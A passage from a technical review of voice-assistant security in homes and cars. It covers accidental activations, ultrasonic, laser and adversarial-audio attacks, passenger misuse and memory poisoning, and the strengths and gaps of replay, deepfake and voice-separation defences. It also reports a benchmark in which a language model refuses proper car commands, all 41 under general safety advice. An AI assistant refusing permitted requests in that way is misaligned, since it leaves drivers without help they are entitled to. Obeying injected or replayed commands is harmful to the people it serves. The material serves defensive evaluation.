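| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 |
| Hey Siri | 9 |

The four Amazon wake words ran on the same model of speaker, so a user could more than halve the number of accidental activations by choosing a different word. Google's and Apple's longer phrases led to even fewer, although their detectors also differ. The best choice also depends on the language. With "Computer" as the wake word, the speaker activated accidentally nine times during English episodes of one comedy, but only once during the same episodes dubbed into German.

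Most causes of accidental activation were phrases that sound like the wake word, such as "a city" for "Hey Siri". Dubois and colleagues also saw activations during Spanish dialogue, singing and mumbled speech, some of which did not obviously resemble a wake word. In the other study, six hours of environmental noise without speech woke none of the devices, but a ringing phone and a car horn in television episodes each woke one.

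### Why the two studies disagree about the HomePod

The HomePod had one of the worst results in one study and the best in the other among the English-language speakers:

| | Dubois and colleagues | Schönherr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 134 hours, played twice | 312 hours, played twice |
| Treated as accidental if | The exact wake word was missing from the subtitles | A replay woke the device again and reviewers heard no wake word or related word |
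| HomePod | 51, or one per 2.6 hours | 9, or one per 35 hours |
| Cortana speaker | 54, or one per 2.5 hours | 198, or one per 1.6 hours |

The confirmation step explains part of the difference. Most of the accidental activations that Dubois and colleagues recorded occurred in fewer than a quarter of the plays. Suppose that a passage has a 5% chance of waking a device each time. The chance that at least one of ten replays wakes it again is:

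1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The stricter study would therefore discard 60% of such cases even though the device did wake. That could reduce the count by a factor of 2.5, but the rates for the HomePod differ by a factor of 13. Differing definitions explain some of the remaining gap, because only the first study counted "Siri" without "Hey" as accidental. Different programmes, rooms and software versions may also have contributed.

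The devices also respond inconsistently to the same audio. In the second study, about three quarters of the confirmed cases on Amazon and Google speakers recurred in at least four of ten replays, while those on the Apple and Microsoft speakers were less repeatable. Dubois and colleagues played the same series in the United States and Britain and found between zero and five activations in common for each device. Some activations of the Echo Dots stopped recurring between November 2019 and February 2020, perhaps because Amazon had adjusted its detector. A buyer therefore can't rely on a single ranking from either study.

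Detectors can also miss the wake word. In the first study, the subtitles contained the word "computer" 60 times, but the Echo Dots listening for it woke only 12 of those times. Ignoring the word in the middle of a sentence is often sensible, but manufacturers face a trade-off because a stricter detector wakes less often by accident and misses more real requests. In April 2020, Google began letting users adjust this balance.

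### What happens after a device wakes

Waking is only the first step towards a recording or an action. Schönherr and colleagues reverse-engineered the software of a first-generation Echo to see what follows. A small detector on the device listens for the wake word and accepts a weaker match while the device is playing music. If it finds a match, the light comes on and the device starts sending sound to Amazon, where a more powerful system checks for the wake word again. If the second check fails, Amazon's system sends the device a command to stop.

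This second check shortens accidental uploads but doesn't prevent them. The Echo had already uploaded one or two seconds of sound by the time the check rejected a wake word, and the upload could last ten seconds or more if the check accepted it. The cloud systems wrongly accepted about half of the accidental activations, depending on the wake word, although Microsoft's accepted only 8 of 197.

In a household where a television plays for four hours a day next to a speaker with the wake word "Alexa", the 100 activations in 312 hours would correspond to roughly five to nine a week. This is a range because each programme was played twice, and a passage may have woken the device on one play or both. Perhaps half of the activations would pass the second check. A speaker further from the television might activate less often, and the study's mix of audio was not typical of an evening's viewing.

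Neither study measured how often an accidental activation led to an unwanted action. This should happen much less often than accidental activation itself, because the words after the false wake word must also resemble a command. The harm to privacy occurs earlier, as soon as the device uploads a conversation. In the American tests by Dubois and colleagues, a tenth of the HomePod's accidental activations lasted ten seconds or longer.

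News reports in 2019 that employees were listening to such recordings caused an outcry, and several companies paused the practice. Apple and Google later settled lawsuits over unintended recordings. The settlements show that accidental activation can be costly for manufacturers, but not how often it happens.

### When a broadcast reaches many homes at once

A television advertisement can wake thousands of devices at once. Walker and colleagues cite several reports of advertisements that issued commands to home assistants, including coverage of a 2017 Burger King commercial. These advertisements use ordinary speech and do not require an attacker outside each home.

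Amazon developed a safeguard against this that uses acoustic fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of known recordings. The first-generation Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined held 50 of them, mostly of advertisements for Amazon's own products, and Amazon replaced most of them every week. If the microphone picked up a match, the device ignored the wake word. Amazon also compared incoming sound with a larger collection on its servers. If someone said the wake word on live television, the company could detect many devices waking to the same sound and tell them all to stop.

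The method has matched advertisements that were not in the database. A larger limitation is that it depends on repetition. It can recognise a stored commercial or a sudden wave of identical activations, but a recording played through one person's door would look like a normal request. Manufacturers may therefore find an attack on a single home harder to detect than an attack on a million homes.

### Assistants built on language models

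The product tests in this section all used earlier versions of home assistants. Amazon, Google and Apple now use language models in Alexa+, Gemini for Home and the current version of Siri. The old attack success rates shouldn't be quoted for these products, but some findings are more likely to carry over than others.

An owner who upgrades the assistant without replacing the speaker could keep the same acoustic weaknesses. A door still reduces sound by about 20 dB, and a microphone that responds to light will do so whatever software the speaker runs. If the new assistant uses the same wake-word detector, accidental activations may also be about as frequent as before.

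Language models could make an assistant's behavior after waking safer or riskier. An older assistant that heard half a sentence from a television drama would usually find no matching command and do nothing. A language model might detect that nobody was addressing it, or it might interpret the fragment as a plausible request and act on it. If an assistant can carry out several steps from one request, each successful intrusion can do more, particularly if the assistant can read messages or make purchases.

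Testers could measure this fairly easily. Schönherr and colleagues published more than 1,000 sounds confirmed to have woken assistants by accident. Testers could play these sounds to two identical speakers, one running the old assistant and one the new, and record how often each wakes, how much audio it uploads and whether it calls a tool. Repeating the plain-speech test through a door would show whether an unfamiliar voice can still operate a lock or an alarm, and under which settings. The test should include the factory settings, because in the earlier studies voice recognition was often off by default and many owners probably never turned it on.

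### What a lack of reported attacks can prove

The attack studies in this section are demonstrations by researchers on their own equipment. The real incidents that Walker and colleagues mention involved television advertisements, not burglaries or thefts. They cite professionals who think a burglar is far more likely to force a door than to hack a smart home. That is a reasonable argument about motives, but it applies less well to an abusive former partner, a neighbour who plays pranks or a flatmate, who may want to frighten or annoy someone and already know where the smart speaker is.

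A lack of reports would be weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. The victim may be out, and an unlocked door leaves no sign of how someone unlocked it. The assistant's history would show an ordinary command, which a household might blame on a child or an accidental activation. The histories also miss a few activations. Dubois and colleagues recorded four on camera that were missing from the companies' logs, and network traffic suggested that the devices had sent audio in three of those cases.

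As with a run of failed trials, how much we can infer from a lack of publicly known attacks depends on the number of attacks and the chance that each becomes public. If each attack independently had a 50% chance of becoming public, there would be only a 3% chance that five attacks all stayed unknown. If the chance were 1%, there could be nearly 300 attacks and still a 5% chance that none became public. A lack of known attacks is therefore good evidence against frequent attacks that people would notice, such as unexpected purchases in thousands of homes, but weak evidence against rare attacks on individuals.

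Manufacturers could find out more than anyone else about misuse of home assistants, because they can see repeated wrong PINs, commands from unfamiliar voices and doors that unlock when nobody's phone is at home. In 2020, Amazon, Google and Microsoft gave users access to their own stored recordings, while Apple only let users delete theirs. Such recordings can help a household investigate a strange event, but estimating how common these events are would require a search across many accounts.

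## Assistants in cars

Drivers can use speech to control navigation, climate settings, media and other cabin features. As Afroze, Zhang and colleagues report in *From Intent to Action* (2026), Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have added features based on ChatGPT to their assistants, and BMW has announced language-model features for its own. While the car is moving, the driver may have only seconds to correct an assistant's mistake.

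### What driving does to the sound

A cabin has little late reverberation, so noise is the main problem. Stefanakis and colleagues model the sound at a cabin microphone as a sum of four parts:

microphone signal = speech + car stereo + driving noise + ventilation

The windows affect all four. Open windows let in wind and road noise, and they also change how the cabin reflects speech, music and the sound of the fan. These are the signal-to-noise ratios in the four cars that the team measured, for a driver speaking at normal effort:

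| Condition | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Parked, windows shut, fan off | 16 to 22 dB |
| Parked, windows shut, fan at its lowest setting | −1.5 to 15 dB |
| 40 km/h, windows shut, fan off | 1.5 to 4.3 dB |
| 90 km/h, windows shut, fan off | −4.0 to −1.1 dB |
| 100 km/h, front windows open about 10 cm, fan off | −10.4 to −8.8 dB |

Most of the loss occurs at low speed. The loss is 15 to 19 dB from parked to 40 km/h, and only another 5 to 7 dB from 40 to 90 km/h. A test in a parked car is therefore a poor guide to performance in a moving one, but a test at town speed covers most of the difference.

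Noise also differs between cars. The lowest fan setting added nearly 18 dB of noise in one car and 6 to 9 dB in the other three. The four cars date from 2000 to 2019, so current models may be quieter.

The car's own loudspeakers can be louder at the microphone than the driver, but an echo canceller like the HomePod's can remove much of their sound. It can't do the same for a video playing on a passenger's phone.

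Microphones vary too. *Effects of automotive microphone frequency response characteristics and noise conditions on speech* (2025) examines how a microphone's frequency range affects word error rate under different driving conditions, and reports that manufacturers typically follow standard recommendations when they specify that range. A test with a studio microphone could pick up an attack that the car's own microphone would filter out, or miss one that the car's microphone would pick up.

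### Speech recognition on the road

The recordings in *AISHELL-5* show how hard it is to transcribe real conversation in a car. They are a corrected version of the data from *ICMC-ASR* (2024), a competition in recognising in-car speech. The speakers chatted freely in Mandarin under more than 60 combinations of driving speed (up to 120 km/h), window position, air conditioning, stereo volume and time of day.

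In one test, the recognisers were told when each person spoke. In the other, the system had to work this out for itself, using the four door microphones to separate the talkers. The scores are character error rates, which count Chinese characters instead of words:

| Recogniser | Timings given | System finds the talkers, older front end | System finds the talkers, neural front end |
|---|---|---|---|
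| Whisper-Small | 51% | 79% | 66% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 30% | 76% | 54% |
| Paraformer | 20% | 74% | 49% |
| Paraformer, retrained on this car's speech | 17% | 67% | 47% |

The choice of front end changed these recognisers' results by 14 to 25 percentage points, so the Chromebook experiment on Qwen2-Audio can't show how an in-car assistant built on that model would respond.

These error rates are probably higher than a driver giving short commands would experience, because free conversation is harder to transcribe, people talked over each other, and newer recognisers are available. The two tests also used different recordings, with only six speakers in each, so the gap between their error rates is a rough measure of how much harder it is to find the talkers.

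When the system has to find the talkers, the scores also combine two kinds of error, characters the recogniser misheard and characters the system credited to the wrong person. This limits their use for safety. If a car lets only the driver change certain settings, a safety evaluation needs a separate rate for the second kind, because a passenger's request that the system transcribes perfectly but assigns to the driver's seat could be more dangerous than one it garbles.

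### Attack sounds played in cars

*DolphinAttack* (2017) described an early attack test on a production car, using ultrasound to send speech that people couldn't hear. Most of the 16 device models were phones, computers and other consumer products, but the researchers also tested the navigation system of an Audi Q3. The system recognised a navigation command in Chinese from up to 10 centimetres away. Someone had already switched on its speech recognition by hand, so the result doesn't show that sound alone could start an interaction.

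With a range of 10 centimetres, the ultrasonic loudspeaker would have to be inside the cabin, close to the microphone. The range for other products varied from 2 centimetres for one iPhone to 175 for another, and was 165 for an Amazon Echo. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences in microphones and other audio hardware, so the Audi's result doesn't carry over to other cars, including later Audis.

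The researchers did not report how road noise affected the attack on the Audi, but they tested background noise with an Apple Watch. The watch recognised a hidden command every time in office noise of 55 to 65 dB, 80% of the time in café noise of 65 to 75 dB, and 30% of the time in street noise of 75 to 85 dB. Stefanakis and colleagues measured 63 to 71 dB in cars at 70 km/h with the windows shut, and 77 to 84 dB at 110 km/h with the front windows open. If a car's microphone behaved like the watch, noise would make the attack less reliable at 70 km/h and often defeat it at 110 km/h with the front windows open. The watch's wake phrase still worked 90% of the time in street noise, so an attack in a noisy car might wake the assistant but fail to deliver a command.

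Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer made recordings in a parked SUV for *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*. They generated everyday sounds, such as a dog barking, that were meant to sound normal to people but make an audio model report something else, such as gunfire. They played the sounds through a desktop studio loudspeaker and recorded them with an iPhone 16 Pro and a professional microphone, each placed 18 inches (46 centimetres) directly in front of the loudspeaker. The engine was off and the windows were closed. The team also recorded outdoors in a noisy part of Hollywood on a Friday evening.

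The researchers show the in-car results only in a chart and state rates only for the outdoor recordings. Outdoors, Audio Flamingo 2, a research audio language model, gave the attacker's chosen label to 18% to 19% of the sounds that the iPhone recorded. The model labels only 40% to 49% of ordinary sound files correctly.

The success rate after playback is also hard to interpret. The misleading sounds succeeded 8% of the time on one dataset and 31% on the other when the researchers supplied them as files. If the 18% to 19% range covers both datasets, playback more than doubled the success rate on the first and lowered it on the second, and the researchers don't explain why. They also used automated judges instead of listeners to check that the sounds still seemed normal.

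The study tested no car assistants, and none of its sounds was a command, so it is more relevant to a car that listens for sirens or collisions than to one that takes spoken requests. The SUV was also nearly as quiet during recording as a car cabin gets. In the cars that Stefanakis and colleagues measured, driving at 70 km/h with the windows shut raised the noise by 18 to 24 dB over the level when parked.

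### Ways for sound to reach the assistant

A passenger can misuse the assistant more easily than any other attacker, because it is designed to understand people in the cabin. The passenger needs no equipment and can speak whenever the driver isn't paying attention. Even if the car can detect which seat a voice came from, it can't be set to ignore all passengers, because many of their requests are legitimate.

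A passenger's words could also affect the assistant's behavior after the trip. Wang and colleagues describe CarMem, a memory system for an in-car assistant that extracts preferences from conversation and uses them in later sessions. They warn that misattributed information can persist in such systems and influence later decisions. If the assistant stored a passenger's remark as the driver's preference, testers who checked only the immediate response would miss the error.

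Phone calls and the radio come through the car's own loudspeakers, so the echo canceller should remove much of their sound. Suppose that a voice on the radio reaches the microphone at 70 dB and the canceller removes 25 dB:

70 − 25 = 45 dB

At 70 km/h, the remaining voice would be around 20 dB quieter than the driving noise. In a parked car with the windows shut, where Stefanakis and colleagues measured 43 to 49 dB of noise, it would be about as loud as the background, so the assistant might pick up some of the words. A parked car therefore tests this protection more severely, even though the driver is easiest to recognise there.

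A sound from outside has to get through the glass or an open window. *Robust Sensor Fusion Algorithms Against Voice Command Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a scenario in which one car closely follows another and sends inaudible commands to the driver-assistance system of the car ahead. In the Audi test, the attack worked only up to 10 centimetres, which doesn't support such a long range. An attack using ordinary speech through an open window of a parked car seems much more plausible, because there is less noise and no barrier.

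An attacker can also reach a car through a smart speaker at home. In 2020, Sugawara and colleagues linked a Ford to Google Assistant through Ford's own integration and sent commands to the assistant by laser. They remotely opened the doors and started the engine. A thief could have taken whatever was inside but couldn't have driven away, because the engine stopped as soon as someone shifted out of park. They also controlled some functions of a Tesla through an unofficial integration but couldn't start the car without its key nearby. Cabin noise doesn't protect against this kind of attack, because the command never passes through the cabin.

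These published tests bear on each route:

| Route | Relevant test | What the test did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | *AISHELL-5* recorded several people talking in a moving car | Whether an assistant obeys a passenger it should refuse |
| Phone call | Chen and colleagues fed hostile recordings directly to audio language models | Car loudspeakers and echo cancellation |
| Radio or streamed media | Two teams played television to home speakers and counted accidental activations | Car stereos, driving noise and echo cancellation |
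| Another device in the cabin | *DolphinAttack* sent a command to an Audi from up to 10 cm | The wake word and current language-model assistants |
| Source outside the car | Walker and colleagues played commands to home speakers through a house window | Car glass, traffic and a moving target |
| Linked home assistant | Sugawara and colleagues opened a Ford and started its engine | Current versions of the integrations |

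Two of these tests involved production cars, and both tests predate the language-model assistants now reaching the market. The table's evidence for the other routes comes from homes, audio files or speech recordings. Evaluators can use it to decide what to test in a car, but not to determine a success rate there.

### Harm without an attacker

On 25 February 2026, a Lynk & Co car hit a guardrail on a Chinese highway after its driver asked the assistant to turn off the interior reading lights and it turned off the headlights instead, according to Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026). InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* says the driver reportedly tried to turn them back on by voice, but Global Times reports that attempts to restore them failed. Nobody was hurt, according to Internet Info Agency (2026),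 which also mentions reports of a similar fault in the Zeekr 001.

The accounts describe a misinterpretation and don't attribute it to noise. The recogniser may have transcribed every word correctly, in which case a word error rate test would have missed the fault. An attack test would probably have missed it too, because the request was harmless and came from the driver.

The failed recovery should have its own test. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres every second, so if a driver needs four seconds to repeat a request and wait for the response, the car covers more than 110 metres in the dark. Testers should check whether the driver can immediately reverse anything that speech can switch off, preferably with a physical control.

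Lynk & Co apologised the next day and sent out a software update. Drivers can now turn off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving. This rule doesn't depend on the assistant understanding the request, so it would also stop a passenger, a radio programme or a hidden command from turning them off by voice. Testers should record the software version, since an update this quick may make a result out of date within a day.

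Afroze and colleagues tested whether language models can make this kind of decision themselves. They wrote 202 scenarios, each with a command, a speaker, the state of the car and a list of available functions. The models had to choose among seven responses, including carrying out the command, refusing it, asking for confirmation and leaving the driver to do it manually. For example, a model should set the temperature when the driver of a parked car requests it, but ask for confirmation when a passenger wants all the doors unlocked. At highway speed, it should leave the driver to control lane assistance manually.

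| Model | Wrongly carried out, of 161 | Proper commands refused, of 41 | Correctly left to manual control, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 17 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2 | 0 | 17 |

The three stronger models rarely acted when they shouldn't have, and most of their mistakes were confusing one way of not acting with another. The smallest model also took few actions it shouldn't have, but this is less impressive because it refused 17 proper commands. When the researchers replaced their detailed rules with general safety advice, it took no actions it shouldn't have, but it refused all 41 proper commands.

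The scenarios were not a random sample of what people ask their cars, so two errors in 161 don't mean that 1.2% of improper requests on the road would succeed. The researchers wrote both the models' rules and the correct answers, so a manufacturer with different rules could get different results.

A more important limitation is that the benchmark contains no sound. Every model received an accurate transcript and was told the speaker's role, whether the car had authenticated the speaker, and whether the car had flagged the speech as a possible recording. A real car has to infer all of this from a noisy signal. The replay detectors that Neri and Virtanen tested in a moving vehicle, for example, were wrong about half the time.

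Errors in this information can easily matter more than the model's own. Suppose a car mistakes a passenger for the driver in 10% of passengers' requests, and only passengers need confirmation to unlock the doors. Even a model that never made a mistake would then skip the confirmation for those requests. Afroze and colleagues conclude that cars need a separate layer of software to check permissions and the state of the vehicle before anything happens. That layer can rely on the speedometer and the gear selector, which noise doesn't affect, but it still needs sound or another sensor to identify the speaker.

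Even a correctly executed command can be dangerous if the conversation distracts the driver. Researchers can study this distraction safely in a simulator. *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) used a motion-based driving simulator with a 120-degree view and two kinds of conversational agent, one running on ChatGPT-4 and one playing prewritten lines. A simulator without realistic cabin noise could underestimate distraction, because drivers on real roads may have to repeat requests or look at the screen to see what the assistant understood. Adding recorded road noise would let researchers measure lane keeping, braking and recognition errors in the same session and see whether drivers make more mistakes when the assistant does.

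## Checks on who is speaking and whether the speech is live

A voice agent in a car or at home has to work out from sound who is speaking and whether the speech is live. Three safeguards are meant to do this. Speaker recognition compares a voice with one already registered with the device, replay detection checks for traces of a loudspeaker or a second room's acoustics, and source separation splits overlapping voices and tests whether they belong to one person.

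### Comparing a voice with an enrolled one

Speaker recognition starts with enrolment. The user says a few phrases, and the device converts them into a list of numbers that describes the voice. It does the same with each later command and measures how well the two lists match, often by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a is the enrolled list of numbers and b is the list from the new command. The similarity is 1 when the numbers in both lists are in the same proportions, and near 0 when the lists are unrelated. The device accepts the speaker if the similarity is above a threshold.

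The list also depends on reverberation, noise and the microphone. If someone enrols by speaking closely into a phone, then gives a command to a smart speaker across an echoing kitchen, these differences would change b and tend to lower the similarity, so the device might reject its owner. A manufacturer can prevent this by lowering the threshold, but then more strangers with similar voices will pass.

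Gong, Yang and colleagues (2019) present *ReMASC*, a collection of genuine and replayed voice commands. They note that speaker verification systems usually have the microphone within half a metre of the user, while home assistants accept commands from several metres away. They add that, for convenience, assistants check voices less strictly, and that Google Home and Alexa did not require the check by default.

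*Piggybacking on Perception* gives two reasons for choosing a defence that needs no enrolled voice. Even perfect speaker recognition would accept a good recording of the owner, and speaker recognition works poorly for guests, who have never enrolled.

### Why replayed speech can carry two rooms

A replayed command has often been recorded in one room and played in another, so it carries the impulse responses of both rooms, while a live command carries only one. *On the Role of Room Acoustics in Audio Presentation Attack Detection*, by Gaubitch and Looney, examines the traces this leaves. Each reflection from the first room produces a full set of reflections in the second. In box-shaped rooms, the number of reflections that have arrived by time t grows with t³ for one room and t⁶ for two in succession. The combined reverberation also lasts longer than that of either room alone.

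The clearest difference is in the frequency spectrum. A room strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, and in theory the standard deviation of these variations is about 5.6 dB. The effects of two rooms add in decibels, and if the rooms are unrelated, so do the variances:

√(5.6² + 5.6²) ≈ 7.9 dB

Gaubitch and Looney checked this with 31 measured and 500 simulated impulse responses. The values centred on 5.6 dB for single responses and close to 8 dB for pairs.

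The theory assumes that the microphone receives more reflected sound than direct sound. The two are equal at the critical distance:

d ≈ 0.057 √(γV / T)

V is the room's volume in cubic metres, T is the reverberation time in seconds, and γ describes how directional the source is and equals 1 if it radiates equally in all directions. In a living room of 50 cubic metres with a reverberation time of 0.5 seconds, the critical distance is about 0.6 metres. Reverberation is less prominent in recordings made closer than that.

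Gaubitch and Looney trained a neural network to estimate the spread from speech, without using any replays in training. On simulated recordings from the ASVspoof competition, the equal error rate was 33% in large rooms with little reverberation and a nearby microphone, but 2% in the most favourable combination of longer reverberation and greater distance. On the competition's real recordings, it was 36% overall and 16% when the attacker's recorder and loudspeaker were both at their greatest distances.

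Reverberation therefore helps this detector, although it makes speech recognition harder. The analysis leaves out noise, which could mask these traces. The theory also applies poorly to cars, because a cabin has little late reverberation.

Synthetic speech is a more basic problem because it was never recorded in a room. When someone plays it aloud, it carries only one room response, as live speech does, so the detector has to find traces of the loudspeaker itself. A loudspeaker has its own frequency response and sends sound out in a different pattern from a person's mouth and head, and a device with several microphones may be able to detect the difference.

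### Replays in rooms, outdoors and in a minivan

Gong and colleagues built ReMASC to test replay detection under realistic conditions. They recorded 50 people giving commands from a list of 132, at distances of 0.5 to 6 metres from four sets of microphones. Each person also held two recorders close by, to represent an attacker's secret recording. They played these recordings, along with some synthetic speech, through four devices, including an iPod and Sony loudspeakers. In a vehicle, they also used the built-in stereo.

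The recordings come from four settings:

- a student plaza with traffic, wind and conversation
- a quiet study room, with 18 combinations of talker and microphone positions
- a lounge with music players and televisions running
- a Dodge minivan driving at 3 to 40 miles per hour (5 to 64 km/h)

The lounge recordings test whether a detector can reject a replayed command but accept a live one given while the television is on, which is a common problem in homes. The full set contains 9,240 genuine and 45,472 replayed recordings. These totals count each microphone set's recording of the same event separately, so there are only about a quarter as many independent events.

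The table shows equal error rates for four detectors. The first number in each cell is for a detector whose training included recordings from the same setting. The second is for one trained only on the other three settings.

| Detector | Plaza | Quiet room | Lounge | Moving minivan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMASC baseline (2019) | 13.5 → 19.9% | 17.4 → 39.9% | 21.3 → 34.6% | 22.1 → 48.9% |
| TECC, an earlier detector | 13.4 → 26.8% | 27.9 → 35.4% | 10.3 → 31.8% | 9.1 → 50.0% |
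| Adaptive beamformer (2025) | 8.1 → 13.8% | 5.8 → 20.3% | 7.5 → 15.1% | 14.0 → 24.2% |
| Acoustic maps (2026) | 13.9 → 27.1% | 19.2 → 41.6% | 11.9 → 28.3% | 21.7 → 43.2% |

The adaptive beamformer comes from *Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection using an Adaptive Learnable Beamformer* (Neri and Virtanen, 2025). It learns how to combine the microphone signals for each recording before classifying the result. The acoustic maps, from *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (Neri and Virtanen, 2026), show how much sound arrives from each direction. The detector that uses them is less accurate but about 50 times smaller, so it could suit a cheap device.

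Every detector did worse in a setting that was missing from its training data. TECC had the lowest error of the four detectors in the minivan when it was trained on data that included the minivan, but did no better than guessing when it wasn't. A good score in a setting used for training is therefore a poor basis for choosing a detector to use elsewhere.

Manufacturers can't collect training recordings in every customer's home, so the error rates in unfamiliar settings are the relevant ones. Even the best detector had error rates of 15% and 20% in the two unfamiliar rooms, and at those rates it would reject three or four of every 20 genuine commands. A manufacturer could adjust the threshold to reject fewer, but the device would then accept more replays. ReMASC has only one vehicle and two rooms, too few to measure how much the error would vary between homes or cars.

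### Changing the microphone

Neri and Virtanen (2025), in *Impact of Microphone Array Mismatches to Learning-based Replay Speech Detection*, studied the effect of the microphone using only recordings from the quiet room. They trained a detector on one microphone and tested it on others. It did better on microphones in the same device than on those in other devices, where it was often no better than guessing.

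About ten minutes of recordings from the new device reduced the error to that of a detector trained only on that device. This is a practical fix for manufacturers, who know which microphones they install. However, the extra recordings came from the same room as the test, so ten minutes may not be enough to prepare a detector for an unfamiliar room.

Using several microphones can help detect replayed speech. On ReMASC's six-microphone device, the adaptive beamformer had an error rate of 10.4% with all six signals and 19.5% with one signal copied six times. *Detecting Replay Attacks Using Multi-Channel Audio* (2020), from the team behind ReMASC, describes an earlier detector whose error on that device fell from 23.7% with one microphone to 16.5% with six. Devices with more microphones don't always do better, though. The adaptive beamformer had its lowest error, 5.2%, on a device with two, but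 that device had an advantage because its genuine recordings from the quiet room were missing due to a fault.

The talker's position may also matter. In their simulation study, Neri and Virtanen trained detectors only on talkers almost directly in front of the microphones. They think this is the most likely reason the detectors failed in the real quiet room, where people spoke from many positions, although a difference in background noise could also have contributed.

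### Cloned speech played through loudspeakers

A deepfake detector classifies a voice as human or synthetic, while replay detection distinguishes live speech from recordings. Playing a cloned voice aloud can hide the traces that a deepfake detector uses.

In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues played human and synthetic speech through 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. They counted human speech as genuine even after replay, so they tested only deepfake detection. The rise in errors after replay, described earlier, came almost entirely from missed fakes. The best detector they trained recognised 98.3% of human speech before replay and 97.7% after, but the share of fakes it caught from one speech generator fell from 100% to 59%.

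Noise alone did not explain the drop. Adding noise to the original files at signal-to-noise ratios of 15 to 40 dB changed the detector's accuracy by at most about three percentage points. Those ratios are typical of a quiet room or a parked car, so the result is little evidence of how the detector would perform in a moving car. Retraining the detector with impulse responses from the replay setups raised the share of fakes it caught to 74% for the same generator, without increasing false positives on human speech.

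In *EchoFake*, Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025) treated both synthetic speech and replayed human speech as attacks. They recorded replays in a meeting room and a small home room, and set aside replays from a larger office, recorded with different equipment, for a harder test. Detectors trained on older datasets averaged only 59.6% accuracy on replayed audio. They also often mistake real people recorded on consumer devices for fakes.

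A detector trained on EchoFake had an equal error rate of 0.27% with familiar equipment and speech generators, but 11.86% with unfamiliar ones. *ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lowered the rate for unfamiliar ones to 3.05% with a detector that learns to judge separately whether speech is human and whether it is a replay. The improvement carried over only partly to Müller and colleagues' recordings. On a scale where 100 means no missed cases and no false positives, the new detector scored 38 for replayed human speech and 40 for replayed fakes, while the other detectors in the comparison scored at most 8 and 26, respectively.

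He and colleagues also made about 185,000 replays of synthetic Chinese speech with 90 pairs of loudspeakers and recording devices, including smart glasses. These are the shares of replayed fakes that their detector classified correctly:

| What was unfamiliar | Replayed fakes identified |
|---|---|
| Speech generator | 97% |
| Loudspeaker or recording device | 83% |
| Both | 74% |

New equipment therefore caused more misses than new speech generators did. The test contained only replayed fakes, so it couldn't measure false positives, and a detector that called everything a replayed fake would have scored 100%. In both this collection and EchoFake, the loudspeaker was never more than 50 centimetres from the microphone, so the results don't show how well these detectors would work on a cloned voice played across a living room.

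Detecting synthetic speech can also shut out some legitimate users. A person with a speech impairment who talks through a speech synthesiser could fail both the speaker check and the liveness check on every command.

### Splitting overlapping voices

The defence in *Piggybacking on Perception* looks for a second voice under the user's. Liu and colleagues call it Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification. It works in three steps:

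1. A neural network splits the recording into a main track and a weaker one. If the second track is too quiet relative to the first, the defence ignores it.
2. The defence compares the voices on the two tracks by cosine similarity. The threshold depends on how loud the second track is, because quiet speech gives a less reliable description of a voice.
3. A speech recogniser transcribes the second track to check that it contains meaningful words, not just a laugh or a cough.

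The defence blocks the command only if the second track is loud enough, seems to come from a different person and contains meaningful speech. Users don't have to enrol their voices, because it compares two voices in the same recording.

Reverberation could make the first step harder by blurring the voices together. A faraway attacker's voice is harder to separate but also less likely to control the agent. A microphone that captures the second voice poorly could make it too quiet to pass the first step, or distort it enough to spoil the comparison. These effects are likely, but Liu and colleagues did not measure them separately.

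In the benchmark of 11 models, the defence lowered the attack success rate for all ten types of attack. The average fell from 49% to 14%. Results for six of them are:

| Attack | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic | 81.55% | 33.95% |
| Pulsed speech | 75.50% | 25.09% |
| Foreign language | 72.36% | 29.00% |
| Near the limit of hearing | 70.55% | 2.32% |
| Dialect | 56.18% | 18.82% |
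| Noise-like speech | 48.95% | 6.18% |

Liu and colleagues also report that the defence detected more than 80% of several types of attack and did especially well on ultrasonic ones. That is hard to reconcile with the table, in which 34% of ultrasonic attacks succeeded. If the defence had blocked more than 80% of them, fewer than 20% could have succeeded. The two results may come from different samples or settings.

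All these figures come from audio files. The paper's abstract says the defence was also reliable in experiments on a phone, but the paper gives no success rates for it over the air.

To measure false positives, the researchers mixed harmless commands with recorded background noise, using 200 commands per setting:

| Background | Commands wrongly blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Station | 0 | 0% |
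| Street traffic | 1 | 0.5% |
| Bus | 2 | 1% |
| Park | 3 | 1.5% |
| Cafeteria | 28 | 14% |
| Office meeting | 70 | 35% |

For this defence, the type of noise matters more than its loudness. Engine noise contains no voice to compare with the user's, but a colleague talking in a meeting is a different person saying meaningful words, which is what the defence is designed to detect. The designers could make it less sensitive, but then it would miss more attacks. A living room with a television on may resemble the cafeteria or the meeting more than the bus, but Liu and colleagues did not report results for a home.

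In crowded places, Liu and colleagues propose asking the user to confirm the command instead of blocking it. The user can still complete the task, though with an extra step. At a 35% false positive rate, someone who gives 20 commands a day during meetings would have to answer seven unnecessary questions. The researchers acknowledge that this burden isn't negligible.

They also warn that the defence is less reliable if an attacker replays the user's own voice or clones it well. The two tracks then seem to come from one person, so replay detection would have to catch the attack.

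### Processing the sound first

A device can also slightly alter all incoming sound to try to destroy a hidden attack while keeping speech intelligible. Sadasivan and colleagues tried this on the noise they had prepared to make Qwen2-Audio write its wake phrase. They tested both the original file and an iPhone recording of it playing through a laptop's loudspeaker.

| Processing | Settings tried | Settings that stopped the original file completely | Settings that stopped the re-recorded version completely |
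|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the sampling rate | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Reducing noise | 4 | 0 | 1 |
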